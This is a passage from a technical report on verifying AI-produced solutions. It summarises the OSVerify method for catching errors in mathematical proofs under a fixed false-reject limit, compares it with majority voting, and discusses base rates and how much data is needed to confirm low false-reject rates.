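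The check in that test was a program that could compute the right answer, and few receivers have such a program. Each check also used the same resources however many steps it covered. If the resources needed grow in proportion to the number of steps, as they might when a model has to read all the work, waiting saves nothing and checking every step uses the least overall.

### Setting a limit on false rejects

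A designer can set a limit on false rejects and then catch as many wrong messages as that limit allows, instead of weighing both kinds of mistake each time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to mathematical proofs, where correct solutions are rare and experts have little time to read wrong ones.

A judge that answers only "pass" or "reject" gives the designer no threshold to adjust. Nie and colleagues asked a model for its verdict 16 times and used the share of "reject" votes as a score. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of correct solutions were rejected. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, this method rejected 38.4% of the wrong solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. More votes helped at first, but the gains soon leveled off, because extra votes only give a more precise estimate of the same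 judgment.

The paper's own method, OSVerify, rejected more wrong solutions by splitting the work into two jobs. One prompt searches the whole solution and then smaller parts of it for possible errors. A second decides whether each suggested error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. With the same model and the same 5% limit, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of the wrong solutions. Training the model for the second job raised this to 89.6%.

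On research-level problems, the share rose from 35.9% with voting to 58.0% with OSVerify and 62.3% after training. OSVerify also did better than voting when both used the same number of tokens.

A message can contain errors and still be right about its main point, so it matters whether an error is minor or serious. OSVerify found errors in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it checked, and experts confirmed the errors, but the main conclusions held after corrections. A receiver that rejected every message with a confirmed error would have rejected all 11 papers.

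OSVerify saves more reading than the voting method when sound messages are rare. If only 10% of solutions were correct, an expert would have to read about 6.8 solutions for each correct one using the voting method, compared with 3.8 using OSVerify. If 87% were correct, as on 2WikiMultihopQA, the figures would be 1.10 and 1.05.

The 5% limit on false rejects would also be far too loose for 2WikiMultihopQA. A detector that rejected 70.4% of wrong messages and 5% of right ones would have a precision of 96% at BIRD's base rate but only 68% at 2WikiMultihopQA's, where the break-even precision is 94%. To reach 94%, it would have to reject no more than about 0.7% of right messages.

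Nie and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same solutions they used for scoring, so a threshold set in advance could do worse. Confirming that a detector rejects very few sound messages also takes a lot of data. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.7%, a team would have to run the detector on more than 400 messages known to be sound without it rejecting any.
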